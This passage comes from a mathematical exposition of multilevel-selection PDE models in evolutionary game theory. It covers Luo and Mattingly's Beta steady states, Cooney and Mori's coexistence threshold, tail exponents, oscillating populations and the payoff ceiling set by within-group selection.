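If λ is less than θ, groups leave the neighbourhood of x = 1 faster than copying replaces them, and all-defector groups outnumber the remaining cooperative ones. If λ is greater than θ, the cooperative groups outgrow the all-defector ones.

For the even spread and λ = 2, the formulas imply that only 0.67 per cent of the initial groups still have a majority of cooperators at time 5. But these groups have multiplied about 11,000-fold on average relative to all-defector groups, and they and their copies make up exactly half of the population.

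When λ exceeds θ, cooperators do not take over completely, because copying also increases the number of groups that will later lose their cooperators. Groups continually fall below one half cooperators, and the number that do so in each unit of time grows by a factor of e^(λ − θ) from one unit of time to the next, relative to the number of groups that were all-defector from the start. Groups that have already lost most of their cooperators therefore remain a fixed fraction of the total, even though those that fell below one half recently outnumber those that did so earlier. If the time a since a group fell below one half is large, its fraction of cooperators is now about e⁻ᵃ, and the share of groups that fell at least that long ago is of order e^(−(λ − θ)a). The share of groups whose fraction of cooperators is below a small value x is therefore proportional to x^(λ − θ), as in a Beta(λ −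 θ, θ) distribution.

At λ = θ the number of groups falling below one half no longer grows. Groups with few cooperators pile up and defectors take over, but slowly. From the even spread with λ = 1, the overall share of cooperators is

x̄(t) = 1/t − 1/(eᵗ − 1),

or 5 per cent at time 20 and 1 per cent at time 100. With λ = 1/2 it is already below 0.005 per cent at time 20.

### The Beta distributions and their mean

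The steady states themselves come from setting ∂f/∂t = 0 in Luo's equation. With h(x) = x(1 − x)f(x), this gives

h′(x)/h(x) = λ(x̄ − x)/[x(1 − x)] = λx̄/x − λ(1 − x̄)/(1 − x).

Integrating and dividing by x(1 − x) shows that f(x) is proportional to

x^(λx̄ − 1) (1 − x)^(λ(1 − x̄) − 1).

This is a Beta distribution with mean x̄, as required. But the calculation works for every x̄ between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many steady states for each λ. Something about the initial population must determine which one the population approaches.

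The exponent θ does not change over time. Near x = 1, transport multiplies every group's distance from x = 1 by e per unit of time, so the groups within distance y at time t started within about ye⁻ᵗ. Without copying, their share would be C(ye⁻ᵗ)^θ = Cy^θ × e^(−θt), so the coefficient of y^θ falls but the exponent stays the same. Copying does not change the exponent either, because groups very close to x = 1 all multiply at nearly the same rate. *A PDE Model for Protocell Evolution and the Origin of Chromosomes* (2021) concludes that a single exponent can characterise the long-run behaviour of a class of initial populations.

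Transport thus reduces the share of groups near x = 1 at rate θ, while copying increases it at rate λ(1 − x̄). In a steady state with cooperators and defectors, these rates must be equal:

λ(1 − x̄) = θ, and so x̄ = 1 − θ/λ.

Comparing the exponent of 1 − x in the density with θ − 1 gives the same answer. The mean fraction of cooperators rises from 0 at the threshold towards 1 as λ grows. It is always 50 per cent at twice the threshold strength and 90 per cent at ten times.

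The constant C does not appear in this result. Luo and Mattingly show why with a mixture of all-defector groups and groups that already follow the Beta distribution. The ratio of Beta-distributed groups to all-defector groups grows by a factor of e^(λ − θ) per unit of time. With λ = 4 and θ = 1, if one group in a thousand follows the Beta distribution at the start, the two kinds are equal in number after 2.3 units.

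### Two starting densities

For an even initial spread (θ = 1), the exact solution is proportional to [e⁻ᵗ + x(1 − e⁻ᵗ)]^(λ − 2), which approaches x^(λ − 2) over time. The area under this limiting curve is finite only if λ is greater than 1, and the long-run density is then (λ − 1)x^(λ − 2).

Luo and Mattingly also solve the equation for the starting density 2(1 − x), for which S(y) = y² and θ = 2. This solution contains one more factor. A group with composition x at time t started with a defector share of

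(1 − x)e⁻ᵗ/[e⁻ᵗ + x(1 − e⁻ᵗ)].

The initial density is proportional to 1 − x, so the density at time t is proportional to (1 − x)[e⁻ᵗ + x(1 − e⁻ᵗ)]^(λ − 3). If λ is greater than 2, the density approaches (λ − 1)(λ − 2)x^(λ − 3)(1 − x) as t increases.

| Starting density | θ | λ | Long-run density | Cooperators at the start | Cooperators in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
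| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3x² | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2(1 − x) | 2 | 4 | 6x(1 − x) | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2(1 − x) | 2 | 2 | none (all groups at x = 0) | 0.33 | 0 |

When group selection has strength λ = 2, a population that starts with an even spread keeps it, but defectors take over a population that starts from the density 2(1 − x). In the second population, the overall share of cooperators falls from 33 per cent to 12 per cent at time 5 and 2.6 per cent at time 20. The decline is slow, as it is at any threshold.

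Just above the threshold, cooperators survive, but the most common groups still have almost none. For the even spread and λ = 1.5, the long-run density is proportional to 1/√x. A third of all individuals are then cooperators, but in a tenth of the groups cooperators make up less than 1 per cent of members. The density remains infinite at x = 0 until λ reaches θ + 1.

### Mixed groups or nearly pure groups

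The mean alone does not tell whether cooperators and defectors live together. A population with 50 per cent cooperators could consist of evenly mixed groups, or of nearly pure groups of each type side by side. Both occur in Luo's model. If λ = 1 and θ = 1/2, the long-run density is proportional to

1/√(x(1 − x)),

which is U-shaped. It is lowest at x = 1/2 and grows without bound at both ends. If λ = 4 and θ = 2, the density 6x(1 − x) has its peak at x = 1/2 and is zero at both ends. The mean is one half in each case, because λ is twice θ.

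| λ | θ | Shape of the density | Groups with at least 90 per cent of one type | Chance that two members of a group differ in type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | U-shaped | 41 per cent | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | Flat | 20 per cent | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2 | Single peak | 6 per cent | 0.40 |

In a single well-mixed population with equal numbers of both types, the chance in the last column would be 0.5.

The equation for the average composition explains this pattern. In a steady state x̄ is constant, so λ times the variance of x among groups must equal the average of x(1 − x). The variance and this average always add up to x̄(1 − x̄), so the variance must be 1/(1 + λ) of that total, which is one half for λ = 1 and one fifth for λ = 4. When selection between groups is weak, only large differences between groups can balance the gains that defectors make inside them. Defectors also gain less in nearly pure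 groups, because they have few cooperators to replace.

No individual group keeps its composition in either case. A group with 99 per cent cooperators falls to 1 per cent in 9.2 units of time unless another group's copy replaces it first, and the same happens to its copies. The distribution stays constant only because groups near x = 1 keep making copies. Under a U-shaped density, most groups are near x = 0 or x = 1, where composition changes slowly.

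In the U-shaped state, some groups are arbitrarily close to all-cooperator, but the share that is exactly all-cooperator is zero. If all-cooperator and all-defector groups were both present in positive shares, the first case of the theorem would apply and the all-cooperator groups would take over.

### An attracting state that is not stable

The all-defector state attracts every population in which λ is at most θ, and every population with no groups near x = 1. Luo and Mattingly show that it is still unstable, meaning that a population slightly different from it may not stay close to it.

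Their example starts with nearly all groups at x = 0 and a tiny share ε of groups at 1 − y, where y is also tiny. The cooperative groups keep a majority of cooperators for about ln(1/y) units of time. By the time they have lost nearly all their cooperators, their number relative to the all-defector groups has grown by a factor of about y^(−λ). If ε is much larger than y^λ, their descendants have by then replaced almost every other group. However small ε is, a small enough y makes this happen while those descendants are still mostly cooperators. A population can therefore start arbitrarily close to the all-defector state, become almost entirely cooperative, and then return towards all defectors. The earlier example, with one group in a thousand at 99.9999 per cent cooperators, followed this course.

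Whether the population returns depends on the kind of disturbance. If the tiny share of new groups is evenly spread over all compositions and λ is greater than 1, the population never returns and instead approaches the Beta distribution with θ = 1.

The all-cooperator state is not stable either. It recovers from any disturbance that leaves some groups purely cooperative. But if a single defector appears in every group, no group remains at x = 1, and all groups then move to x = 0 in the deterministic equation.

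### The dependence on the initial tail

One objection is that the theorem makes the fate of the whole population depend on a vanishingly small part of it. The exponent θ describes S(y) only in the limit as y goes to zero, so no finite sample of groups can determine it. Two populations can have the same fate or opposite fates regardless of how similar they look.

Populations A and B both have λ = 4. In population A, 99.9 per cent of the groups consist only of defectors and the rest are evenly spread over all compositions. In population B, the groups are evenly spread between 0 and 99.9 per cent cooperators. The table gives the overall share of cooperators.

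| Time | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

Population B is an even spread of groups with the most cooperative thousandth missing, and without those groups defectors take over. In population A, that thousandth is enough to raise the share of cooperators from almost nothing to 75 per cent.

Without mutation, selection can only increase types that are already present, so the outcome must depend partly on the initial population. Ackleh, Cleveland and Thieme (2014), in *Selection-Mutation Differential Equations*, prove that pure selection leads to the fittest types provided that the initial population includes those types or others arbitrarily close to them. Luo and Mattingly's theorem requires not only that groups exist arbitrarily close to x = 1, but also that their number not shrink too fast as x approaches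 1.

The growth argument partly answers the objection by showing which part of the tail matters at any given time. Up to time t, the outcome depends mainly on groups that started at least about e⁻ᵗ from x = 1. Population B behaves much like a complete even spread until about time ln 1000, or 6.9, when its most cooperative groups fall to one half. Therefore, if S(y) follows a power of y down to some small distance, one can use the Beta distribution as an approximation for a limited time without knowing S(y) at smaller distances.

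But that time is not always long. If we start from the even spread with λ = 2, which is a steady state, and remove all groups within one billionth of x = 1, no group has a majority of cooperators after 20.7 units of time. If we instead make one group in a billion purely cooperative, such groups make up half of the population after the same time. With s = 0.02, this time corresponds to only about a thousand offspring per individual. So changes far too small to observe can reverse the outcome within a biologically meaningful period.

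Some distributions have no single tail exponent. As x approaches 1, groups may alternate between relatively common and relatively rare, at ever smaller distances. Cooney and Mori describe such a tail by two exponents, the smaller where groups are most common and the larger where they are rarest. In Luo's model, defectors take over if λ is below the smaller exponent. If λ is above it, the share of cooperators keeps returning above some positive level, but the population never settles into a steady state. With λ = 4 and exponents 1 and 2, for example, the average share of cooperators up to time t keeps fluctuating, and in the long run it stays between 0.50 and 0.75. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (2024) describes this as a possible source of long-time oscillations.

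Nearly all-cooperator groups probably matter beyond this equation. Cooney points out that they were also important for the emergence of cooperation in simulations of early cell-like compartments by Markvoort and colleagues. But the theorem doesn't determine which value of θ to expect in nature, because the equation preserves the initial exponent. That value must depend on how groups first form, unless processes the equation leaves out, such as drift, mutation or migration, remove the dependence on initial conditions.

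## The coexistence threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Luo's model keeps the defector's advantage constant and makes group reproduction increase linearly with the share of cooperators, x. In most games, the defector's payoff lead π(x) varies with x, and the group's average payoff G(x) is not linear. For these more general models, Cooney and Mori proved when cooperators and defectors coexist and which distribution of groups the population then approaches. Below, λ denotes Cooney's Λw_G/w_I.

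### The theorem

Cooney and Mori make three assumptions about the rates:

- π(x) and G(x) have continuous derivatives for all x from 0 to 1.
- π(x) is positive at every composition, including x = 0 and x = 1.
- G(1) is larger than G(0), so all-cooperator groups reproduce faster than all-defector groups.

The initial population must also have a positive, finite tail exponent θ. The threshold is then

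λ* = θπ(1)/[G(1) − G(0)].

If λ is above λ*, the population approaches a steady-state density in which both types are present. If λ is below λ*, defectors take over. They also take over when λ equals λ*, at least if G(x) > G(0) for every x > 0.

Every Prisoner's Dilemma meets the three assumptions. The advantage π(x) is a straight line from P − S at x = 0 to T − R at x = 1, and both ends are positive. Since G(1) = R and G(0) = P, the threshold becomes

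λ* = θ(T − R)/(R − P).

The numerator contains T − R, what a defector gains by exploiting a group whose other members all cooperate, which determines how fast a nearly all-cooperator group loses its cooperators. The denominator R − P is the advantage of an all-cooperator group over an all-defector group. The exponent θ enters as it did in Luo's model, because group selection must be stronger when highly cooperative groups are scarce. Multiplying all four payoffs by the same number, or adding the same number to each, leaves λ* unchanged.

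The coexistence threshold does not depend on the sucker's payoff S, so it is the same whether a cooperator among defectors loses a little or a great deal.

The theorem also applies beyond games and to processes other than reproduction. It covers groups whose members imitate one another, for example under the Fermi rule, which replaces the payoff gap π(x) with tanh(sπ(x)/2), where s is how sensitive individuals are to payoff differences. Because this function never exceeds 1, even a very large temptation to defect raises the threshold by only a limited amount under this rule.

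### The donation game

In the donation game, π(1) = c and G(1) − G(0) = b − c, so

λ* = θc/(b − c).

This is Luo's threshold translated into Cooney's λ. In the running example, with b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, it equals 0.5. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* rearranges the condition λ > λ* into a rule for the ratio of benefit to cost:

b/c > 1 + θ/λ.

With θ = 1, cooperation needs a benefit of more than twice the cost when λ = 1, and more than eleven times the cost when λ = 0.1. As λ grows, the required ratio approaches 1, which means that any help worth more than it costs can persist. In a single well-mixed group no ratio is high enough. (The rule looks like the criterion b/c > 1 + n/m for groups that split, but that one compares fixation probabilities in finite populations.)

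The same paper adds a synergy d to the game, an extra payoff to each cooperator when two cooperators meet. The threshold is then θ(c − d)/(b − c + d). A positive d lowers the numerator by reducing the temptation to defect in a cooperative group, and raises the denominator by increasing that group's payoff. In the running example, d = 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, and d = −0.5 raises it to 1.

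Cooperation can also be a matter of degree. In another game from the paper, an individual with effort e receives (a − e) times its partner's effort. If defectors make no effort and cooperators make effort e, then π(1) = e² and G(1) − G(0) = e(a − e), so λ* = θe/(a − e). With a = 10 and θ = 1, cooperators with effort 1 earn 9 in an all-cooperator group, and the threshold is 0.11. Cooperators with effort 5 earn 25, the most possible, but need λ above 1. Their groups are nearly three times as productive, but a defector's advantage over them is 25 times as large, so they need group selection nine times as strong.

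### From one solvable family to all Prisoner's Dilemmas

In a 2018 paper, Cooney derived the threshold for games with T = R + 2 and P = S + 1, which include a common textbook version of the Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0). In these games π(x) = 1 + x, and the replicator equation has an exact solution because 1/x² − 1 grows by a factor of e² per unit of time. Cooney could therefore follow each group explicitly, as Luo and Mattingly had done, and found the threshold 2θ/(R − P).

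That did not establish the general rule, because π(0) = 1 and π(1) = 2 in every game of the family. The 2 in the formula could have been π(1), twice π(0), or something else that involves mixed groups.

For most payoffs, a group's composition over time has no convenient formula. *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas* (Cooney, 2019) bounds each path between two simpler ones. In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, the defector's advantage always lies between 1 and 2, so cooperators decline faster than they would if it were fixed at 1 and more slowly than if it were fixed at 2. If a group starts with 99 per cent cooperators, these bounds place the fraction of cooperators after 3 units of time between 0.20 and 0.83, and the true value is 0.33.

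Using such bounds and a proof that the tail exponent stays constant, Cooney identified the threshold for all Prisoner's Dilemmas. Defectors take over below the threshold. Above it, there are infinitely many steady states with cooperators, and Cooney only conjectured that the population approaches the one with the same tail exponent as the initial population. Cooney and Mori proved this conjecture.

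### The principal growth rate

Cooney and Mori's proof avoids explicit paths altogether. It starts from a simpler equation, in which groups copy themselves but their copies replace no one:

∂f/∂t = ∂/∂x [x(1 − x)π(x)f] + λG(x)f.

The total number of groups now changes over time, and dividing by it gives back the solution of the original equation. The problem is thus to find which groups contribute most to the total after a long time.

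The growth argument for Luo's model carries over, except that a group near x = 1 now moves away from it at rate π(1) and copies itself at a rate close to λG(1). Groups that have some mixed composition x at a late time t therefore started at a distance of about A(x)e^(−π(1)t) from x = 1, and each has since multiplied by about B(x)e^(λG(1)t), where A(x) and B(x) do not depend on time. Multiplying their initial share by this growth gives the order

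e^([λG(1) − θπ(1)]t).

All-defector groups multiply by a factor of e^(λG(0)t) over time t. In the long run, the whole population of groups grows at the larger of the two rates λG(0) and λG(1) − θπ(1), called the principal growth rate. The threshold λ* is the value of λ at which the two rates are equal.

The table shows the rates for the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, where λ* is 0.5.

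| Groups | Growth rate | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-defector from the start | λG(0) | 0 | 0 |
| Descended from groups near x = 1 | λG(1) − θπ(1) | −0.5 | 1 |
| All-cooperator from the start, if any | λG(1) | 0.5 | 2 |

All-cooperator groups have the highest rate, so they take over if a positive share of them exists at the start, as in Luo's model.

The threshold does not depend on mixed compositions because no group stays mixed for long. In the donation game with c = 1, a group takes 4.4 units of time to fall from 90 to 10 per cent cooperators, wherever it started. The time it spends above 90 per cent has no upper limit. It is 11.6 units for a group that starts one millionth away from x = 1, and 25.4 units for one that starts a million times closer. If groups between 10 and 90 per cent reproduced twice as fast, each line of descent would multiply by an additional fixed factor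 on its way down, which would change B(x) but not the exponential rate. The sucker's payoff likewise affects B(x) but not the exponential rate, because it matters little to a group in which cooperators rarely meet a defector.

The assumption of smooth rates makes this argument exact. The copying rate of a group at a small distance y from x = 1 differs from λG(1) by at most a constant multiple of y. Because y grows exponentially along the path, the sum of these differences stays bounded however long the path takes.

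The last step is to show that the distribution converges. Above the threshold, Cooney and Mori find a bound, valid at all times, on the fraction of groups that can accumulate near x = 0. The bound ensures that no part of the population concentrates at x = 0 in the limit, so the factors A(x) and B(x) alone determine the final proportions of group compositions.

### The steady-state density

The resulting density is proportional to

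x^(ν − 1) (1 − x)^(θ − 1) g(x), with ν = (λ − λ*)[G(1) − G(0)]/π(0).

Here g(x) is a positive, bounded function that depends on π and G at mixed compositions. As in the Beta distributions of Luo's model, the initial tail exponent θ sets the shape near x = 1. Near x = 0 the shape depends on ν, which measures how far λ is above the threshold. If ν is between 0 and 1, the density is infinite at x = 0, and all-defector or nearly all-defector groups are the most common. At the threshold, ν is zero and the area under the density is infinite, so no such steady state exists.

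The advantage π(0) appears in ν but not in λ*. When defectors have a large advantage in groups with few cooperators, ν is small and more groups have almost no cooperators. At mixed compositions, g(x) contains the factor 1/π(x) because groups pass quickly through compositions where defectors have a large advantage.

For Prisoner's Dilemmas, the density has an explicit formula. The table compares three games, each with θ = 1 and λ at twice its threshold, and gives each density up to a constant factor.

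| Payoffs T, R, P, S | π(x) | G(x) | λ* | Density at λ = 2λ* | Cooperators overall | Groups with at least 90 per cent cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0, −1 | 1 | 2x | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 10 per cent |
| 3, 2, 0, −3 | 3 − 2x | 2x² | 0.5 | x^(−2/3) (3 − 2x)^(−10/3) | 0.63 | 27 per cent |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 + x | 1 + 3x − x² | 1 | x (1 + x)^(−6) | 0.41 | 4 per cent |

The first game is the running example. The second differs only in the sucker's payoff, which is −3 instead of −1. This leaves the threshold at 0.5 but, surprisingly, raises the overall share of cooperators from 50 to 63 per cent. Mixed groups lose cooperators faster and earn less, so there are fewer of them. The share of groups with less than 1 per cent cooperators rises from 1 to 6 per cent, but the share with at least 90 per cent cooperators rises by more.

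The share has to rise because, at twice the threshold, the average payoff over all groups is halfway between P and R in any Prisoner's Dilemma. In the second game an evenly mixed group earns only a quarter of what an all-cooperator group earns, so more cooperators are needed to reach the midpoint. In the third game an evenly mixed group earns 2.25, above the midpoint of 2, so 41 per cent cooperators are enough. The share of cooperators therefore depends on the full functions π(x) and G(x), although the condition for their survival does not.

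### Populations with no single tail exponent

For populations without a single tail exponent, Cooney and Mori define their two exponents through S(y), the share of groups that start within distance y of x = 1. Both equal θ if a tail exponent exists:

- The lower exponent is the largest number such that, for every smaller power Θ, S(y)/y^Θ goes to zero as y does. It describes the distances at which cooperative groups are relatively common.
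- The upper exponent is the largest number such that, for every smaller power Θ, S(y)/y^Θ comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again, though it may rise in between. It describes the distances at which such groups are relatively rare.

(Cooney and Mori call the lower one the "supremum" exponent, although it is the smaller of the two.)

For example, suppose 90 per cent of the groups start with only defectors, and the rest start at distances of 10⁻¹, 10⁻², 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹⁶ and so on from x = 1, with the exponent doubling each time. Suppose also that the share of groups at each distance is set so that S(y) = y there. At y = 10⁻⁸, for instance, one group in 10⁸ is at least that cooperative. No groups start between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻⁸, so just below y = 10⁻⁸, S(y) drops to 10⁻¹⁶, the square of 10⁻⁸. The lower exponent is therefore 1 and the upper exponent is 2.

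In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and λ = 2, the overall share of cooperators in this population never settles down:

| Time | Cooperators overall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 0.97 |
| 21 | 0.07 |
| 30 | above 0.99 |
| 42 | below 0.01 |
| 60 | above 0.99 |

At time t, only groups that started within about e⁻ᵗ of x = 1 are still mostly cooperative, so gaps in the initial distribution become periods in which cooperative groups are scarce. Groups that started 10⁻⁸ from x = 1 dominate the population until cooperation in them collapses at about time 18. Groups that started 10⁻¹⁶ away are still cooperative then, but they were initially 10⁸ times rarer, and their descendants do not form a majority until about time 23. Cooperation in these groups collapses at about time 37. The distances shrink so fast that each cycle lasts twice as long as the one before, and the swings do not die out.

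Even the average share of cooperators up to time t keeps oscillating between 0.60 and 0.75 in the long run. Cooney and Mori prove that the population cannot converge to a steady-state density whenever the two exponents differ and cooperation survives.

Survival still has a sharp threshold. It is the same formula with the lower exponent in place of θ:

λ* = (lower exponent) × π(1)/[G(1) − G(0)].

Below this value defectors take over, as before. Above it, cooperators survive in the sense ecologists call weak persistence, which means that their overall share exceeds some fixed positive level at arbitrarily late times. Only the lower exponent matters here because cooperators need only occasional periods in which highly cooperative groups are common enough to multiply and replace the rest. The upper exponent affects how badly cooperators do between these periods.

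Weak persistence is a much weaker guarantee than convergence, because it allows cooperators to become arbitrarily rare between recoveries, and in a real population they could die out while rare. It also relies on differences between groups that are possible only if the groups are enormous. In a group of a million individuals with at least one defector, x is at least one millionth below 1, so with groups of that size the example would have no classes beyond 10⁻⁴.

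## Why strong selection between groups need not produce the best groups

Above the threshold, stronger selection between groups raises the population's average payoff. In the donation game, where all-cooperator groups are best, this payoff approaches that of the best possible group as λ grows. It need not do so in Prisoner's Dilemmas where a mixed group earns more than a group of cooperators, because a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two cooperators do (S + T > 2R). As a biological example, Cooney cites experiments by MacLean and colleagues in which, under some conditions, yeast populations had the highest fitness when they contained both invertase producers and non-producers.

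Even in these games, the long-run average payoff cannot exceed G(1), the payoff of an all-cooperator group, however large λ is. Cooney and Mori call this ceiling the "shadow of lower-level selection".

### The ceiling at steady state

Let Ḡ be the average of G over all groups in a steady state, and let J(x) = x(1 − x)π(x)f(x), the rate at which groups fall past composition x. Setting ∂f/∂t = 0 in Cooney's equation gives

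J′(x)/J(x) = λ[Ḡ − G(x)]/[x(1 − x)π(x)].

Near x = 1, the right-hand side is close to λ[Ḡ − G(1)]/[π(1)(1 − x)]. Integrating, and then dividing J by x(1 − x)π(x), shows that the density f behaves there like

(1 − x)^(λ[G(1) − Ḡ]/π(1) − 1).

A steady-state density must have finite area. Near x = 1, the area under a power of 1 − x is finite only if the exponent is greater than −1, which requires the average payoff Ḡ to be less than G(1). The same calculation near x = 0 shows that Ḡ must be greater than G(0).

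The exponent also determines Ḡ exactly. It must equal θ − 1, because the tail exponent does not change over time, and so

Ḡ = G(1) − θπ(1)/λ = (λ*/λ)G(0) + (1 − λ*/λ)G(1).

The average payoff thus rises from G(0) at the threshold towards G(1) as λ grows, and the formula does not include the payoffs of mixed groups.

The reason is the same balance near x = 1 that determined the steady states of Luo's model. Groups made up almost entirely of cooperators must copy themselves faster than the average group to offset their losses to selection within groups, which occur at rate θπ(1). They can do this only if G(1) is greater than Ḡ.

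### A game in which mixed groups do best

Cooney's solvable family of games has G(x) = γx − x² and π(x) = 1 + x, with payoffs R = γ − 1, S = −1, T = γ + 1 and P = 0. If γ is between 1 and 2, the best group has a fraction γ/2 of cooperators and a payoff of γ²/4. For γ = 1.5, the best group has 75 per cent cooperators and a payoff of 0.5625, compared with 0.5 for an all-cooperator group. For the same γ and θ = 1, the threshold is 2/(γ − 1) = 4.

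The steady-state density is proportional to

x^(λ(γ − 1) − 2θ − 1) (1 − x)^(θ − 1) (1 + x)^(θ − 1 − λγ),

which for γ = 1.5 and θ = 1 becomes x^(λ/2 − 3) (1 + x)^(−3λ/2).

| λ | Average payoff | Cooperators overall | Most common composition | Groups with at least 75 per cent cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 1.4 per cent |
| 16 | 0.375 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 2.5 per cent |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.8 per cent |
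| 100 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.3 per cent |
| No upper limit | approaches 0.5 | approaches 0.5 | approaches 0.5 | approaches 0 |

At λ = 8, twice the threshold, the average payoff is 0.25, less than half that of the best group. It is also below 0.42, the average payoff when groups are initially spread evenly. As λ grows, the population concentrates at 50 per cent cooperators, where a group earns the same payoff as an all-cooperator group. Groups with 75 per cent cooperators or more always make up less than 3 per cent of the total, and beyond a certain point stronger selection between groups makes them rarer.

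For γ = 2.5, the group payoff instead rises all the way to x = 1, where it is 1.5, and the threshold is 1.33. The average payoff again approaches G(1) as λ grows, but only all-cooperator groups earn that much, so nearly all groups must approach full cooperation. The overall share of cooperators is 72 per cent at λ = 8 and 92 per cent at λ = 40.

### Why groups do not stay at the best composition

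Suppose that γ = 1.5 and every group starts at the best composition, 75 per cent cooperators. Each group's copies also start there, but defectors outbreed cooperators in both the originals and the copies. After one unit of time, every group has 38 per cent cooperators and earns 0.43. Nothing in the model raises the share of cooperators inside a group, so the population can keep groups at 75 per cent only if more cooperative groups keep falling to that level. In the long run, these groups must come from near x = 1, so how fast their supply grows depends on G(1).

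As in the derivation of the threshold, passing through mixed compositions changes the size of a line of descent only by a limited factor. While a group falls from near x = 1 to composition x, the difference between its payoff and G(1), added up over time, is

H(x) = ∫ₓ¹ [G(s) − G(1)]/[s(1 − s)π(s)] ds.

For γ = 1.5, G(s) − G(1) equals (1 − s)(s − 0.5), which is positive between 50 and 100 per cent cooperators. H(x) is 0.056 at 75 per cent, peaks at 0.085 at 50 per cent, and falls to 0.012 at 25 per cent. A line of descent that passes through the mixed compositions therefore gains at most a factor of e^(0.085λ) over one that always earns 0.5. For λ = 8, this factor is about 2.

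The function H also explains why the population concentrates at 50 per cent cooperators. Groups with 75 per cent cooperators reproduce fastest, but those with 50 per cent have already passed through the whole favourable range, so their lineages have multiplied the most. The steady-state density contains the factor e^(λH(x)), which outweighs the other factors when λ is large. At λ = 100 it is 17 times as large at 50 per cent as at 75 per cent.

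Cooney and Mori prove this for general rates. If H has a single highest point and it lies below x = 1, the population gathers at that point as λ grows, and G(x) = G(1) there. In every Prisoner's Dilemma with S + T > 2R, groups at this point have fewer cooperators than the best group.

With a more complicated G(x), the population can instead end up with too much cooperation. Take π(x) = 1 and

G(x) = 0.28 − (1 − x)(x − 0.7)(x − 0.4).

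An all-cooperator group earns 0.28, and the best group, with 53 per cent cooperators, earns 0.290. But groups with between 70 and 100 per cent cooperators earn slightly less than 0.28. As a group moves down from x = 1, it accumulates a deficit of 0.025 by 70 per cent and recovers only 0.008 of this between 70 and 40 per cent, so H is highest at x = 1. Cooney and Mori show that in such cases the population approaches full cooperation as λ grows, at least if θ is greater than 1.

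### Very strong selection and no selection within groups

Without selection within groups, each group keeps its composition, and the population gathers at the best composition. This may seem to contradict the results above. Why should a tiny amount of selection within groups make such a difference?

Selection between groups needs time to act. Suppose that γ = 1.5, λ is extremely large and the groups start evenly spread. Selection between groups first brings nearly all groups close to 75 per cent cooperators. Over a longer period, however, the lines of groups that multiply most are those that started above 75 per cent and have since fallen below it. Nearly all groups have about 65 per cent cooperators at time 0.6, 55 per cent at time 1.5 and 51 per cent at time 2.5.

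One unit of time is 1/w_I, so weaker selection within groups delays this decline but does not prevent it. With w_I = 0.02, a time of 2.5 corresponds to about 125 offspring per individual. A population observed for a much shorter period could look as if selection between groups had produced the best groups.

### The ceiling as an average over time

The steady-state formula does not cover populations that never settle down. For these, Cooney and Mori prove a version of the ceiling that applies to the average payoff over time. They return to the simpler equation in which copies replace no other groups. The total number of groups N(t) then grows at rate λḠ(t), so if N(0) = 1,

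(1/t) ∫₀ᵗ Ḡ(s) ds = ln N(t)/(λt).

The left-hand side is the average payoff up to time t. The right-hand side approaches the larger of G(0) and G(1) − θπ(1)/λ, which equals the principal growth rate divided by λ. If the population has no single tail exponent, replacing θ with the lower exponent gives the highest level to which the average keeps returning. This level also cannot exceed G(1).

A population that starts with a positive share of all-cooperator groups reaches the ceiling exactly, because these groups take over even if mixed groups earn more. For γ = 1.5, such a population ends with 100 per cent cooperators and a payoff of 0.5, although groups with 75 per cent cooperators would earn a higher payoff of 0.5625.

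The limit on H gives an explicit bound for γ = 1.5. For every initial population and every λ, the average payoff up to time t is at most

0.5 + 0.085/t.

A population can therefore exceed the ceiling temporarily. If all groups start with 99 per cent cooperators, the average payoff stays above 0.5 for the first 2.5 units of time, peaking at 0.5625 at time 1.8, and falls to 0.07 by time 5. A population that keeps oscillating can exceed the ceiling repeatedly, provided that periods of lower payoff offset the periods above it. Cooney and Mori leave open whether oscillating populations also gather at compositions with G(x) = G(1) when λ is large.

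### When all-cooperator groups have little advantage

As γ falls towards 1, mixed groups remain productive but all-cooperator groups lose their advantage over all-defector groups. The table shows the consequences for θ = 1.

| γ | Threshold λ* | Best composition | Payoff of the best group | Composition approached as λ grows | Payoff approached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
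| 1.5 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.05 | 40 | 0.525 | 0.276 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

At γ = 1 the group payoff is x(1 − x). An evenly mixed group earns 0.25 while both kinds of pure group earn nothing, so selection between groups favours mixtures as clearly as it can. Yet for any positive, finite θ, defectors take over at every λ. Groups near x = 1 multiply no faster than all-defector groups, so nothing offsets the rate 2θ at which selection within groups removes them. In the steady-state formula, the exponent of x becomes −2θ − 1, and the area near x = 0 is infinite whatever λ is. (The game is then no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, because R equals P.)

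### Assumptions behind the ceiling

The proof requires π(x) to be positive at every composition. If defectors lost their advantage at some mixed composition, groups could remain there indefinitely, and their payoff would also matter in the long run.

The rates must also be smooth at x = 1, so that a tiny share of defectors hardly changes a group's payoff. If even a few defectors raised the payoff by a fixed amount, for instance by doing a specialised task, groups made up almost entirely of cooperators would have a payoff above G(1), and that payoff would be the ceiling.

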